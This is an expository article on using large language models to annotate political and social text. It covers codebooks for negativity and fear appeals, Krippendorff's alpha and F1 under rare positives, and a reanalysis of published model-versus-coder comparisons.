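# Large Language Models as Annotators of Political and Social Text: Reliability, Validity and Training-Set-Size Curves

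## Measuring a concept in text: coders, codebooks and models

Content analysis turns texts into data. People read speeches, news stories, advertisements or social media posts, record what each one contains according to written rules, then count and compare the records. Political scientists use the method to study whether election campaigns are growing more hostile, and communication researchers use it to study how newspapers treat the challenger in a local race. For most of the method's history, the readers were students or research assistants, called coders. Researchers now often give the coders' job to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed eight leading social science journals from 2022 to late 2025 and found 27 papers in which researchers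 had prompted such a model to measure something. In 25 of them, the model annotated or coded data.

The codebook is a set of written rules that defines the concept, lists the categories and explains how to handle awkward cases. A label is what a coder or a model records about one text. Researchers score a set of labels by comparing it with reference labels, which usually come from human coders. Human coders make mistakes and disagree, so a mismatch between a model and the reference labels may be the coder's error.

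### From a concept to a label

Desai and colleagues build on *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), which describes how an idea becomes data in four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people may mean by a word like "negativity". The researcher chooses one meaning and writes it down. This chosen definition is the second level, called the systematized concept. The third level is the indicators, meaning any procedure that produces scores. In content analysis, the indicator is the codebook together with the coders or the model applying it. The fourth level is the scores themselves, here the labels. Researchers may also return to earlier levels, for example when a batch of strange labels leads them to fix the codebook or rethink the definition.

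The levels help sort out disagreements. Two scholars who differ over whether "negative" implies "unfair" are arguing about the background concept, and careful coding can't settle that. Adcock and Collier would set the argument aside when checking a measurement and ask only whether the labels fit the researcher's definition. They also want that definition to be longer than one sentence, because a single sentence leaves too much of the meaning open.

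### Negative campaigning

The political scientist John Geer defines negativity as any criticism one candidate makes of another during a campaign, according to Vanderbilt University's *Negative ads play crucial role in political campaigns, says Vanderbilt professor* (2006). Under this definition, "My opponent voted against the school budget" is negative even if it is true, polite and relevant.

*Rethinking the Concept of Negativity* points out that many citizens instead call a campaign message negative when it strikes them as unfair, and that a researcher interested in that reaction should collect data on perceived unfairness. Both definitions are reasonable, but they pick out different texts. A coder or model asked only whether a post is "negative" has no basis for choosing between them. Desai and colleagues found that about half of the papers they reviewed named their concept in a word or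 short phrase and did not define it.

Researchers who agree on the definition of a concept can still measure it with different codebooks. Many political advertisements praise the sponsor for fifteen seconds and attack the opponent for fifteen more, and a codebook needs a rule for labeling them. *What is Negative about Negative Advertisements?* (Allen and Stevens, 2015) compares five codebooks from the American literature on this point. One gives the whole advertisement a single label for its main purpose: attack, promote or contrast. Another uses a five-point scale that is later collapsed into three categories. A third records whether the emphasis on negative content is absent, minor or major. Kathleen Hall Jamieson's method splits the advertisement into idea units and calculates the share of words that belong to attacks, while Geer's labels each appeal as positive or negative.

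Earlier comparisons could not separate the effect of the coding rules from that of the advertisements, because scholars had used different rules on different advertisements. For the 1988 presidential race, one scholar had found 83 per cent of advertisements negative and another pair 37 per cent. Allen and Stevens had one team of students apply all five codebooks to the same 531 advertisements from the 2008 US campaign. Under four codebooks, between 43 and 49 per cent of the advertisements fell in the most negative category. Under Kahn and Kenney's, which records major or minor emphasis, 59 per cent did. Across advertisements, the five measures correlated at 0.87 or higher, which looks like near-agreement.

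Allen and Stevens used five codebooks to estimate how turnout in 103 television markets varied with the share of negative advertisements on air. Four codebooks gave a positive relationship, with coefficients from 0.13 to 0.16. Kahn and Kenney's gave −0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For contrast advertisements, four codebooks gave clearly negative coefficients and Kahn and Kenney's gave a clearly positive one, 0.26. These estimates are not reliable evidence about turnout, because the markets are few and the relationships weaken once the sample is split by the volume of advertising. But the coders and the advertisements were the same throughout, so the differences in sign came from the codebook alone.

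For example, one advertisement in the set, by the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights lobby, opened with a warm story about owning a gun and then attacked Barack Obama. Coders who judged the advertisement as a whole put it in the most negative category. When the same coders judged it piece by piece, they counted the story as positive material, so the attack score was 50 per cent and the advertisement was classed as a contrast advertisement.

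### Fear

Fear needs more care because the word can describe the speaker, the audience or the subject matter. Three invented sentences about the same hospital show the difference.

- A message that arouses fear: "Vote for them, and the next time your child stops breathing the ambulance will be an hour away."
- A message that expresses fear: "I lie awake worrying about what will happen to my mother if the hospital closes."
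- A message that only describes a threat: "The ministry plans to close the hospital in June, which would add twenty minutes to the average ambulance journey."

A fear appeal is a message, like the hospital-and-child sentence, that presents a threat so as to arouse fear in its audience. Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, defines emotional appeals as communications intended to elicit an emotional response, and describes fear appeals as those whose content and imagery people associate with threat. A coder cannot observe from the text whether a message arouses fear, because that is a fact about its readers. Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, make the same point using a distinction from the philosophy of language between what an utterance literally means, what the speaker intends by it, and what effect it has on listeners. They judge the effect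 by far the hardest to measure. A workable codebook therefore has coders judge whether the wording seems built to frighten, which they must infer from the text.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The sentence about the sleepless night can express fear in a diary, but it can also appeal to fear when a candidate reads it out in a campaign video, probably wanting viewers to share the worry. A codebook has to specify how much of the setting coders may take into account.

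Researchers who confuse these categories can measure the wrong thing. Shankaran and colleagues report that many datasets label fear as an emotion, but very few label it as a persuasion strategy. A model trained on the emotion datasets could easily flag the worried daughter and miss the attack on "them". They also use a narrower term, fear speech, for communication that deliberately portrays a target, such as a group or institution, as a cultural, societal or existential threat. An anti-smoking advertisement is a fear appeal, but it need not attack any group of people.

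A message can be negative, frightening or both. The sentence about the child is both. "My opponent voted against the school budget" is negative but not frightening, and a leaflet about smoking frightens without criticising a candidate. Coding only the transcript of an advertisement, by hand or by machine, also misses the part of a fear appeal carried by images and music. Brader showed campaign advertisements to 286 Massachusetts adults during a 1998 primary race, varied the images and music, and found that the fear cues made viewers more vigilant and easier to persuade.

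### What coders have to do

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar whose agreement coefficient appears below, requires in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that coders receive the same written instructions and nothing else, work without discussing the task with one another, and have ordinary enough qualifications that other people could replace them. Coders who are close friends, receive undocumented training, or settle hard cases by discussion will agree more often, but their agreement is weak evidence that strangers with the same codebook would produce the same labels.

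Krippendorff separates stability (one coder repeats the work and gets the same result), replicability (independent coders with the same instructions get the same result) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Researchers usually aim for replicability because a trusted standard rarely exists. The same terms apply to models, but running one model twice with the same prompt tests only its stability, because both runs share the model's systematic tendencies.

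### Ways to label text with a model

A generative language model calculates the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, describe labelling as a restricted case of this. The researcher writes an instruction that ends where the label belongs, and the most probable continuation becomes the label. They add that this label may be wrong.

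Prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds a handful of labelled examples. Finetuning changes the weights by training the model further on labelled examples of the task. Researchers can finetune a generative model or an encoder model, a smaller kind of language model such as BERT or DeBERTa that classifies text without generating any. A typed decision model also generates no text, and returns a probability for each option in a set the user defines.

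| Approach | What the researcher supplies | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot prompting | Codebook rewritten as instructions, and a fixed answer format | Generated text containing a label |
| Few-shot prompting | The same, plus a few labelled examples | Generated text containing a label |
| Finetuned encoder model | A training set of labelled texts, and the computing power to train | A score for each category |
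| Finetuned generative model | Training examples that pair a text with the desired answer, and usually more computing power | Generated text containing a label |
| Typed decision model | Names and descriptions of the options, and a cut-off if the study needs yes-or-no labels | A probability for each option |

With a prompt, the researcher can give the model the codebook's definition directly and revise it in an afternoon. An encoder model finetuned in the usual way gets no definition. It learns whatever pattern the coders' labels contain, including their mistakes, so changing the definition means relabelling the training set. With prompting, however, the researcher must extract the label from generated text and decide what to do when the model refuses to answer. Refusals could distort the data if they cluster on certain topics.

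Every approach in the table also needs reference labels for testing. Fang and colleagues insist on keeping the test texts out of the prompt examples and the training data, since overlap would inflate the model's score. They also recommend setting the required level of agreement before labelling starts, based on what the later analysis needs. Their running example measures how specific a student's weekly study goal is, using a rubric with a definition, three scores (0, 1 and 2) and a sample student answer for each score. Four annotators with PhD-level expertise agreed above 0.85 in a pilot, so Fang and colleagues expect similar performance from a model. They consider it unrealistic to require near-perfect agreement from a model when humans agree only moderately.

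### Scoring labels against a reference

Suppose the reference labels mark 10 of 200 posts as fear appeals. A model marks 12, and 8 of those are among the 10.

Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right, here 8 of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference positives that the model found, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

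which comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot buy a good F1 score by marking everything positive. Each category has its own F1 score, and researchers often average them over the categories, which gives the macro F1.

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, gives a much more flattering score. The model above made 6 errors in 200 posts, so it is 97 per cent accurate, but a useless model that answered "no" every time would be 95 per cent accurate.

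### Reliability, validity and Krippendorff's alpha

Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity is the extent to which the scores capture the concept as the researcher defined it. Adcock and Collier link reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and validity to systematic error, or bias, which pushes them all in one direction. Methodologists disagree about whether scores with a lot of random error can still be valid on average. Scores can also be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that labels every mention of an opponent as an attack is perfectly consistent but mislabels every compliment.

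The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two coders give the same label. Its trouble is that coders agree on some texts by luck, and they do so more often when there are few categories or when one category dominates. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the coders actually show and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if labels had no connection to the texts. Perfect agreement gives 1. Labels that might as well have been dealt out at random give 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number.

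For two coders, two categories (0 and 1) and no missing labels the formula reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o₀₁ / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the total number of labels (twice the number of texts), n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of 0s and 1s among them, and o₀₁ is the number of texts on which the coders differ. In Krippendorff's example, two coders label ten items and differ on four. The 20 labels are 14 zeros and 6 ones, so α = 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6), or 0.095. The coders agreed on 60 per cent of the items, which is barely better than chance.

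Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and it can treat small disagreements on a ranked scale as less serious than large ones. Weighting disagreements by size changes the result a good deal. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five observers rate on a four-step scale how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a challenger's chances. Alpha was 0.76 when the steps were treated as ranks and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were one step apart.

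The online textbook chapter *Inter-Coder Agreement* notes that Krippendorff proposes alpha thresholds of 0.80 or 0.67 for reliable data. But an alpha calculated from a sample of texts is only an estimate. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled their data many times and estimated that the true value behind their alpha of 0.76 lies between 0.71 and 0.81, with a probability of about 95 per cent that it is below 0.80.

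### When positives are rare

Negative posts may be common in a campaign, while fear appeals can be a few in a hundred. The share of texts marked positive, meaning that the concept is present, has a large effect on alpha. Suppose two coders disagree on 4 of 100 texts. If each marks 4 texts positive and they agree on 2 of those, alpha is about 0.48. If each marks 50 positive and they agree on 48, alpha is about 0.92.

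| | Rare positives | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both coders say positive | 2 | 48 |
| Only coder A says positive | 2 | 2 |
| Only coder B says positive | 2 | 2 |
| Both say negative | 94 | 48 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Brennan-Prediger coefficient | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| F1 for positives, B scored against A | 0.50 | 0.96 |

With rare positives there are 192 negative and 8 positive labels, so α = 1 − 199 × 4 / (192 × 8) = 0.48. With balanced labels there are 100 of each, so α = 1 − 199 × 4 / (100 × 100) = 0.92. The 4 disagreements lower α more in the rare sample because random labelling in the same proportions would produce only about 8 disagreements in 100 texts, compared with about 50 in the balanced sample.

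The Brennan-Prediger coefficient instead defines chance agreement as the agreement coders would reach by picking categories with equal probability, regardless of how often they actually used each one. With two categories, chance agreement is 0.50, so the coefficient is (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92 in both samples.

Specialists have long disagreed about which behaviour is right. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that alpha dominates in communication research, but that since 2013 a growing number of authors have complained about paradoxes in alpha and its older relative, Cohen's kappa. *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) illustrates the complaint with an invented case. Three raters guess the experience of seven pilots and give identical answers for six of them,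 and 20 of their 21 ratings are the same number. Alpha for this team is zero, lower than for a team that disagrees about every pilot but spreads its ratings over the scale. Quarfoot and Levine also had eight experts rate twelve geometry problems on fourteen scales. For one scale with lopsided ratings, reliability ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 depending on the coefficient. The sample was tiny, with standard errors often around 0.2, but rounding or noise is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, since every coefficient used the same ratings.

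Hayes and Krippendorff hold the opposite view. They object that the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which they call by its older name, S, rises when the codebook contains categories that coders seldom or never use. An author could therefore raise it by adding a category that no coder uses.

The two camps are measuring different things. Suppose two coders each get any text wrong one time in fifty, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 4 texts in 100, whatever the mix of texts. If 50 of the 100 texts are truly positive, their labels will on average match the balanced column of the table. If only 2 are, each coder will mark about 4 texts as positive, the 2 real positives and 2 false alarms, and their labels will match the rare column. The coders are equally careful in both cases, which is why the value stays at 0.92. In the rare case the data are much worse, because half of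 the positive labels are false, and only alpha reflects that.

Researchers studying fear appeals are usually most interested in the positives, so alpha gives them a more useful warning than raw agreement. But alpha is a poor basis for comparing coders or models across datasets with different shares of positives. It is also unstable when positives are few. If the coders in the rare sample had still marked four texts each but had three positives in common instead of two, alpha would have been 0.74. If one coder had marked four texts and the other none, alpha would have been just below zero, with raw agreement still at 96 per cent.

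Precision also depends on the share of positive texts in the corpus. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to balance the categories in their test set, which is sensible because a random sample of 100 texts might contain only two fear appeals, too few to estimate recall reliably. But a model that mislabels one in fifty texts in each category would have a precision of 0.98 on a balanced test set and about 0.50 on a corpus where 2 per cent of the texts are positive. Anyone using a balanced test set has to reweight the result to the real share of positives before trusting the model's positive labels.

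## Comparing models with human coders: negativity and fear

Researchers usually test a model as a coder by comparing its agreement with human coders to the agreement among those coders. If the model agrees with a coder about as well as a second coder would, they conclude that it can do the coder's job. The strength of this conclusion depends on who the coders were, how many texts they coded in common, and how many of those texts contained the concept being coded.

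### The early comparisons

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) prompted ChatGPT zero-shot to label 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, stance, topic and framing. Its accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than that of crowd-workers hired through Amazon's MTurk platform. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price.

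They also reported that ChatGPT had higher intercoder agreement than trained annotators. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, point out that a model's intercoder agreement measures only its stability, so comparing it with the agreement between two different people unfairly favors the model.

Crowd-workers are also a weak benchmark. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues used a stricter one, expert labels for Spanish news articles, and compared how closely models and outsourced coders matched them on five tasks, including spotting nuanced political criticism. The models did consistently better. This is useful for anyone who would otherwise have outsourced the work, but it doesn't show that a model can replace the experts.

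Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, avoided having to choose reference coders by using a task with a known answer. GPT-4 predicted a politician's party from a single tweet, choosing between the country's two largest parties, in 11 countries. On 500 American tweets, it was correct 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 86.0 per cent for the majority vote of three researchers with PhDs and 80.8 per cent for a BERT classifier finetuned on 10,000 tweets. Two of the three experts and eight of ten crowd-workers attributed a tweet praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month to a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly classified the author as a Republican, and the explanation it generated when prompted linked the topic to opposition to abortion.

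The design also removes a bias that Törnberg identifies in other comparisons. When human labels serve as the reference, a classifier trained on the same coders' labels has an advantage over a prompted model because it can learn to reproduce their mistakes, which then count as correct. But negativity, unlike a politician's party, is not a matter of record, so identifying party correctly is weak evidence that a model can identify negativity. In 2024, Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg compared GPT-4 with expert coders on negativity in political texts from four countries.

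### Negative tweets in the US Senate races

*Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (Hartman and Törnberg, 2026) is the most extensive test on negative campaigning. It tests two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini, against two existing sets of human labels.

Vladislav Petkevic and Alessandro Nai produced one of these sets from tweets by candidates in the 2018 US Senate elections. They defined negativity broadly, counting any tweet that contained an explicit attack on or critique of an opponent. One coder labelled each of the 1,186 tweets, and agreement among coders on a random 200 was 0.790 (Krippendorff's alpha). Hartman and Törnberg ran both models on all the tweets with three versions of the prompt.

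| Content of the prompt | Alpha with the coder, GPT-4o | Alpha with the coder, GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codebook definition only | 0.860 | 0.855 |
| Definition and a system message (standing instructions) | 0.795 | 0.838 |
| Definition, system message and a further user message | 0.728 | 0.831 |

GPT-4o's top score of 0.860 was higher than the 0.790 among the human coders, but the same model scored 0.728 with the longest prompt. Based on the published F1 scores, GPT-4o disagreed with the coder on about 83 of the 1,186 tweets with the shortest prompt and about 160 with the longest. A researcher with no labels to check against could easily have picked the longest prompt, reasonably assuming that more guidance helps.

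The gap between the model's 0.860 and the human coders' 0.790 is uncertain because the two figures come from different samples. If two coders labelled the 200 tweets and about half were negative, an alpha of 0.790 would mean 21 disagreements, and 0.860 would mean 14. The model's advantage is therefore about seven tweets, a difference that could arise by chance in another random sample of 200. This suggests that GPT-4o with a good prompt agreed with the coder about as well as another coder would have.

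Hartman and Törnberg chose the best prompt using the same 1,186 tweets that they used for the final score, so 0.860 is the best of six results and may be inflated. With this many tweets the inflation is probably small, and much smaller than the 0.13 difference between GPT-4o's best and worst prompts. Choosing the prompt on some of the tweets and scoring it on the rest would have removed the doubt without requiring more data.

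Hartman and Törnberg also report that both models beat the classifier Petkevic and Nai had trained, whose F1 scores were 0.810 for tweets without attacks and 0.830 for tweets with them. GPT-4o scored 0.932 and 0.928. The classifier was a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, tested on only 234 tweets, so beating it is weak evidence that the two models would beat a modern finetuned model.

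### Negative posts in the European Parliament campaigns

The other set of labels is harder. Ulrike Klinger and colleagues had coded Facebook posts by political parties in the 2014 and 2019 European Parliament campaigns, in ten languages. Their definition was stricter and separated a negative tone from negative campaigning. Under it, only 65 of 2,043 British posts (about 3 per cent) were negative. Thirteen coders labelled the same 150 British posts, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.464.

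At the British rate, 150 posts would contain about five negative ones, so the human benchmark depends on very few posts. It also covers only Britain. Each of the other countries had a single coder, so we don't know how reliable those coders were in their own languages.

With the original codebook as the prompt, alpha against the British coder was 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.347 for GPT-4o-mini. Hartman and Törnberg then rewrote the prompt to match the stricter definition and added labelled examples, making it a few-shot prompt. Alpha rose to 0.435 for GPT-4o and 0.371 for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that the models performed comparably to human coders.

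Measured by alpha, that is roughly true for Britain, but alpha is low for both the models and the human coders. Most of the other published figures are much higher, but they are nearly useless here. GPT-4o-mini with the adjusted prompt had an accuracy of 0.963 and a Brennan-Prediger coefficient of 0.927, against a coefficient of 0.895 for the human coders. A program that answered "not negative" to every post would have done better than both, with an accuracy of 0.968 and a coefficient of 0.936.

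The same problem affects the results by country, where Hartman and Törnberg report accuracy, the Brennan-Prediger coefficient and a weighted F1 score. The weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two categories in proportion to their size, so when 96 per cent of posts are not negative, it mostly reflects how well the model classifies those posts. Hartman and Törnberg take the weighted scores, at least 0.89 in nearly every country, as evidence of consistent performance across languages.

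The published figures are enough to work back to how many negative posts the model actually caught. Spain shows the method. The coder labelled 2,394 posts and marked 98 of them negative. An accuracy of 0.956 means about 105 disagreements. Let TP be the number of posts that both coder and model marked negative, and TN the number that neither did. Then

TP + TN = 2,289

F1 for negative posts = 2TP / (2TP + 105)

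F1 for the rest = 2TN / (2TN + 105)

and the weighted F1 is 0.041 times the first score plus 0.959 times the second. Hartman and Törnberg report 0.944 for it, and that value requires TP to be about 10. So GPT-4o-mini caught about 10 of the 98 posts that the Spanish coder had marked.

The table applies the same calculation to every country. Because the published figures are rounded, the calculated column could be off by two or three posts at most. For Britain, where Hartman and Törnberg also report alpha, the reconstructed counts give the same value, 0.371.

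| Country | Posts | Marked negative by the coder | Of these, also marked by GPT-4o-mini (calculated) | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "not negative" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 2,276 | 267 | 98 | 0.907 | 0.883 |
| Hungary | 1,339 | 148 | 32 | 0.886 | 0.889 |
| Poland | 1,315 | 128 | 36 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Spain | 2,394 | 98 | 10 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Austria | 823 | 81 | 33 | 0.936 | 0.902 |
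| Britain | 2,043 | 65 | 24 | 0.963 | 0.968 |
| Germany | 1,373 | 46 | 21 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Sweden | 1,031 | 43 | 11 | 0.966 | 0.958 |
| France | 1,508 | 35 | 10 | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| Croatia | 1,069 | 29 | 4 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| Netherlands | 385 | 19 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| Ireland | 508 | 2 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.996 |

Across the twelve countries, the model identified about 280 of 961 negative posts, or 29 per cent. In six of the countries, labelling every post "not negative" would have been more accurate than using the model.

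This also changes which languages appear hard. The ranking of countries by weighted F1 almost exactly follows how rare negative posts were. Ireland, with two negative posts, ranks first, and Hungary and Italy, with the highest shares, rank last. Hungary has the lowest weighted F1, 0.867, and Hartman and Törnberg suggest this may be because Hungarian is not an Indo-European language. But the model caught a larger share of the negative posts in Hungary than in Spain, Croatia or the Netherlands.

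Some of the misses may be the coders' errors, since the human coders agreed poorly with one another on the British posts. This cannot be checked because each country had only one coder. For the same reason, it is unclear why the Italian coder marked 12 per cent of posts negative and the French coder 2 per cent. The campaigns may have differed, or the coders may have judged negativity differently.

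The two models also made different kinds of error. On the British posts, the published figures imply that GPT-4o caught about 47 of the 65 negative posts but also marked about 90 that the coder had not. GPT-4o-mini caught 24 and marked about 34 that the coder had not. Their accuracies are close, at 0.947 and 0.963, but a researcher estimating how common attacks are would count about 137 with GPT-4o and about 58 with GPT-4o-mini.

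### Eighteen million tweets for $156

After running these tests, Hartman and Törnberg used GPT-4o-mini to label 18,066,672 tweets that 5,439 parliamentarians in 19 European countries had posted between 2017 and 2022. This cost $156, or less than a thousandth of a cent per tweet, which is about 1/350 of the upper limit Gilardi and colleagues gave for ChatGPT in 2023. The cost was low partly because the instructions and tweet together averaged only about 107 tokens (words or pieces of words). No team of human coders could label a corpus of this size, so the alternative to a large language model in such a study is a small sample, an expert survey or a trained classifier.

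For this job, Hartman and Törnberg went back to the broad definition from the Senate study, because it is closer to Geer's, and added the word "party" to it. The test in ten languages used the strict definition on Facebook posts, and the broad definition was tested only on American tweets in English. Neither test covers the broad definition applied to tweets in, say, Polish. The good result on the Senate data makes it plausible that the model does well there too, since attacks are more common and easier to recognise under the broad definition, but this is an extrapolation. They acknowledge that six of the sixteen languages in the corpus had no human labels.

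The share of negative tweets ranged from 9 or 10 per cent in Iceland and Ireland to 32–37 per cent in Spain and Slovenia. Slovenian and Icelandic are among the languages without human labels, so the two ends of this ranking are partly untested. Comparisons between parties in the same country are more reliable, because a tendency to over-label Slovenian tweets would affect government and opposition alike. Hartman and Törnberg found that the share of negative tweets was about 7 to 9 percentage points lower for parties in the cabinet than for other parties. The estimate was almost the same when they included only the countries whose languages they had tested.

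They are careful about much of this. They note that the human and model figures do not come from identical texts, ask readers to interpret the European comparison conservatively, and recommend using the method alongside existing ones.

### Fear appeals and emotional intensity

The evidence on fear is thinner and more indirect. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) studied which propaganda techniques language models use when asked to write propaganda. To count the techniques automatically, they finetuned RoBERTa, an encoder model, on news articles in which annotators had marked each technique. One of these is "appeal to fear", defined as building support for an idea by instilling anxiety or panic about an alternative, which is close to the definition of a fear appeal used here. The detector's F1 score for this technique was 0.79 on sentences from the news articles.

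They then checked the detector against people on 200 new articles written by Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One annotator labelled all 200, and two others labelled 100 each. They compared the number of fear appeals marked in each article, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in the count more than small ones. Kappa was 0.78 and 0.77 between annotators, and 0.52, 0.45 and 0.45 between the detector and the three annotators.

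Overall, the annotators agreed with each other most on fear, but fear was also the technique with the widest gap between annotators and detector. On "loaded language" (words chosen for their strong emotional charge), the detector did as well as the annotators. It agreed with them at 0.70 to 0.75, and they agreed with each other at 0.77 and 0.66. A plausible reason for the difference is that the detector handles one sentence at a time, and a threat often builds up over several sentences, while a single word can be loaded.

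These figures could mislead in either direction. The annotators were two of the paper's authors and a member of their lab, who had already trained together and discussed their disagreements on an earlier batch of articles, so strangers with the same instructions might agree less. The comparison also uses counts per article, so two raters who each marked three fear appeals in entirely different places would be in perfect agreement. The texts came from a model instructed to write either propaganda or neutral news, which probably makes the fear appeals cruder and easier to recognise than those in a real campaign.

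The detector is a finetuned classifier, so the result is not direct evidence about prompted models. Jose and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 in which prompted models did significantly worse than finetuned ones at detecting propaganda techniques, but much stronger models have appeared since.

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) tested prompted models on emotional intensity, as well as sentiment, political leaning and sarcasm. Eight model set-ups and 33 people, most of them academics with PhDs, rated sentences on five-point scales, with 25 sentences for each quality. The models included four from OpenAI, one of them used with two different prompts, along with Gemini, Llama and Mixtral.

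For emotional intensity, the models agreed with one another more (alpha = 0.85) than the human coders did (0.65). But five of the eight set-ups used models from the same company, and all the models were trained on similar text, so they are likely to share tendencies and would be expected to agree closely whether or not they were right.

The models' ratings averaged 3.19, lower than the human average of 3.44, and the difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 averaged 3.43, almost the same as the people, while GPT-3.5 averaged 3.00. Bojić and colleagues read this as evidence that GPT-4 captures emotional nuance better than the other models. But similar averages cannot show that, because a model that rated calm sentences high and agitated sentences low could have the same average as the human raters. Testing whether GPT-4 ranked the sentences as people did would require comparing the ratings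 sentence by sentence.

Emotional intensity is also a different concept from fear. One of the study's sentences at the top of the scale describes a man shouting and dancing with joy. A model could rate intensity perfectly and still be unable to tell a fear appeal from a worried diary entry. The study does suggest that models may compress emotional scales, which matters for anyone who wants to count texts above a given level of intensity.

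### One model, 27 tasks

A study of one concept in one dataset can't show how often LLM annotation fails. Pangakis and Wolken used GPT-4 to replicate 27 annotation tasks from 11 articles in journals such as *Science Advances* and the *American Political Science Review*. For one task, crowd-workers had labelled posts on the social network Gab for fear speech. For another, experts had labelled quote tweets as negative, neutral or positive towards the message or politician quoted.

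They turned each study's original coding instructions into a prompt, had GPT-4 label 250 texts, and revised the prompt after looking at the errors. They then scored the revised prompt on 1,000 other texts.

| Across the 27 tasks | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

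Precision and recall were both above 0.7 on eight of the 27 tasks, and at least one of the two was below 0.5 on nine. Even within a single dataset of congressional speeches from a study of immigration, F1 was 0.811 for one task and 0.259 for another. A good result on one concept is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another, even in the same texts.

Some of the worst scores probably come from rare categories. In one task only 0.04 per cent of the texts were positive, and at that rate even a careful coder's positive labels would mostly be false alarms. Other failures had more to do with the concept being coded. GPT-4 did well on tasks that resembled summarising and worse on those that needed a sense of the conversation around a text or cultural knowledge, such as telling apart references to national, racial and religious identity. The length and reading difficulty of the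 texts made no difference. Revising the prompt usually helped, but only a little.

Pangakis and Wolken also looked at whether agreement between human coders predicts the model's performance, using the 21 tasks for which the original studies had reported agreement. GPT-4 did poorly on tasks where the coders had agreed poorly, but above that level of agreement there was hardly any relationship. Jose and colleagues' result for fear, where people agreed well with each other but the detector did not agree well with them, fits this pattern, although it concerns a different kind of model.

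GPT-4 had higher recall than precision in 20 of the 27 tasks, so it usually flagged too many texts. The researchers suggest using it as a first pass and having people review every text it flags. That would have worked badly with GPT-4o-mini on the European Parliament posts, because it missed about 70 per cent of the negative ones and reviewers would never have seen them. Whether a model flags too many or too few texts depends on the model, the prompt and the definition, so anyone using one has to measure this on their own texts before deciding how to divide the work between the model and people.

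### Benchmarks that the model may have seen

Pangakis and Wolken chose their datasets because of the risk of contamination. Language models are trained on huge collections of web text, and many of the datasets researchers use to test them are on the web, labels included. A model may therefore reproduce labels it saw in training, and its score will then overstate how well it would label new texts. Contamination is hard to rule out for commercial models because their makers do not publish their training data.

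All 11 datasets were behind a password or came directly from the original researchers. GPT-4's training data may well include some of the posts and speeches, but it is very unlikely to include the coders' labels. Hartman and Törnberg chose their benchmarks for a similar reason, as neither set of labels is public. In Törnberg's earlier test, the answers are more likely to be in the training data, because politicians' tweets are online under their names. As a check, Törnberg also ran the test on randomly chosen users, whose party is not public knowledge.

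Pangakis and Wolken suggest that contamination may explain why GPT-4 did worse on their tasks than in earlier studies. Their design cannot confirm this, because their tasks also differ from the public benchmarks in subject, difficulty and label quality, any of which could lower the scores. Separating the causes would require similar tasks labelled by the same coders, with some labels published before the model was trained and the rest kept private. Until someone does that for political text, high scores on public datasets should be discounted somewhat, though nobody knows by how much.

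Their GPT-4 results date from 2023, and models have improved a lot since. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicates 14 political science papers with 13 models and reports that recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another.

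## Judging models where human coders disagree

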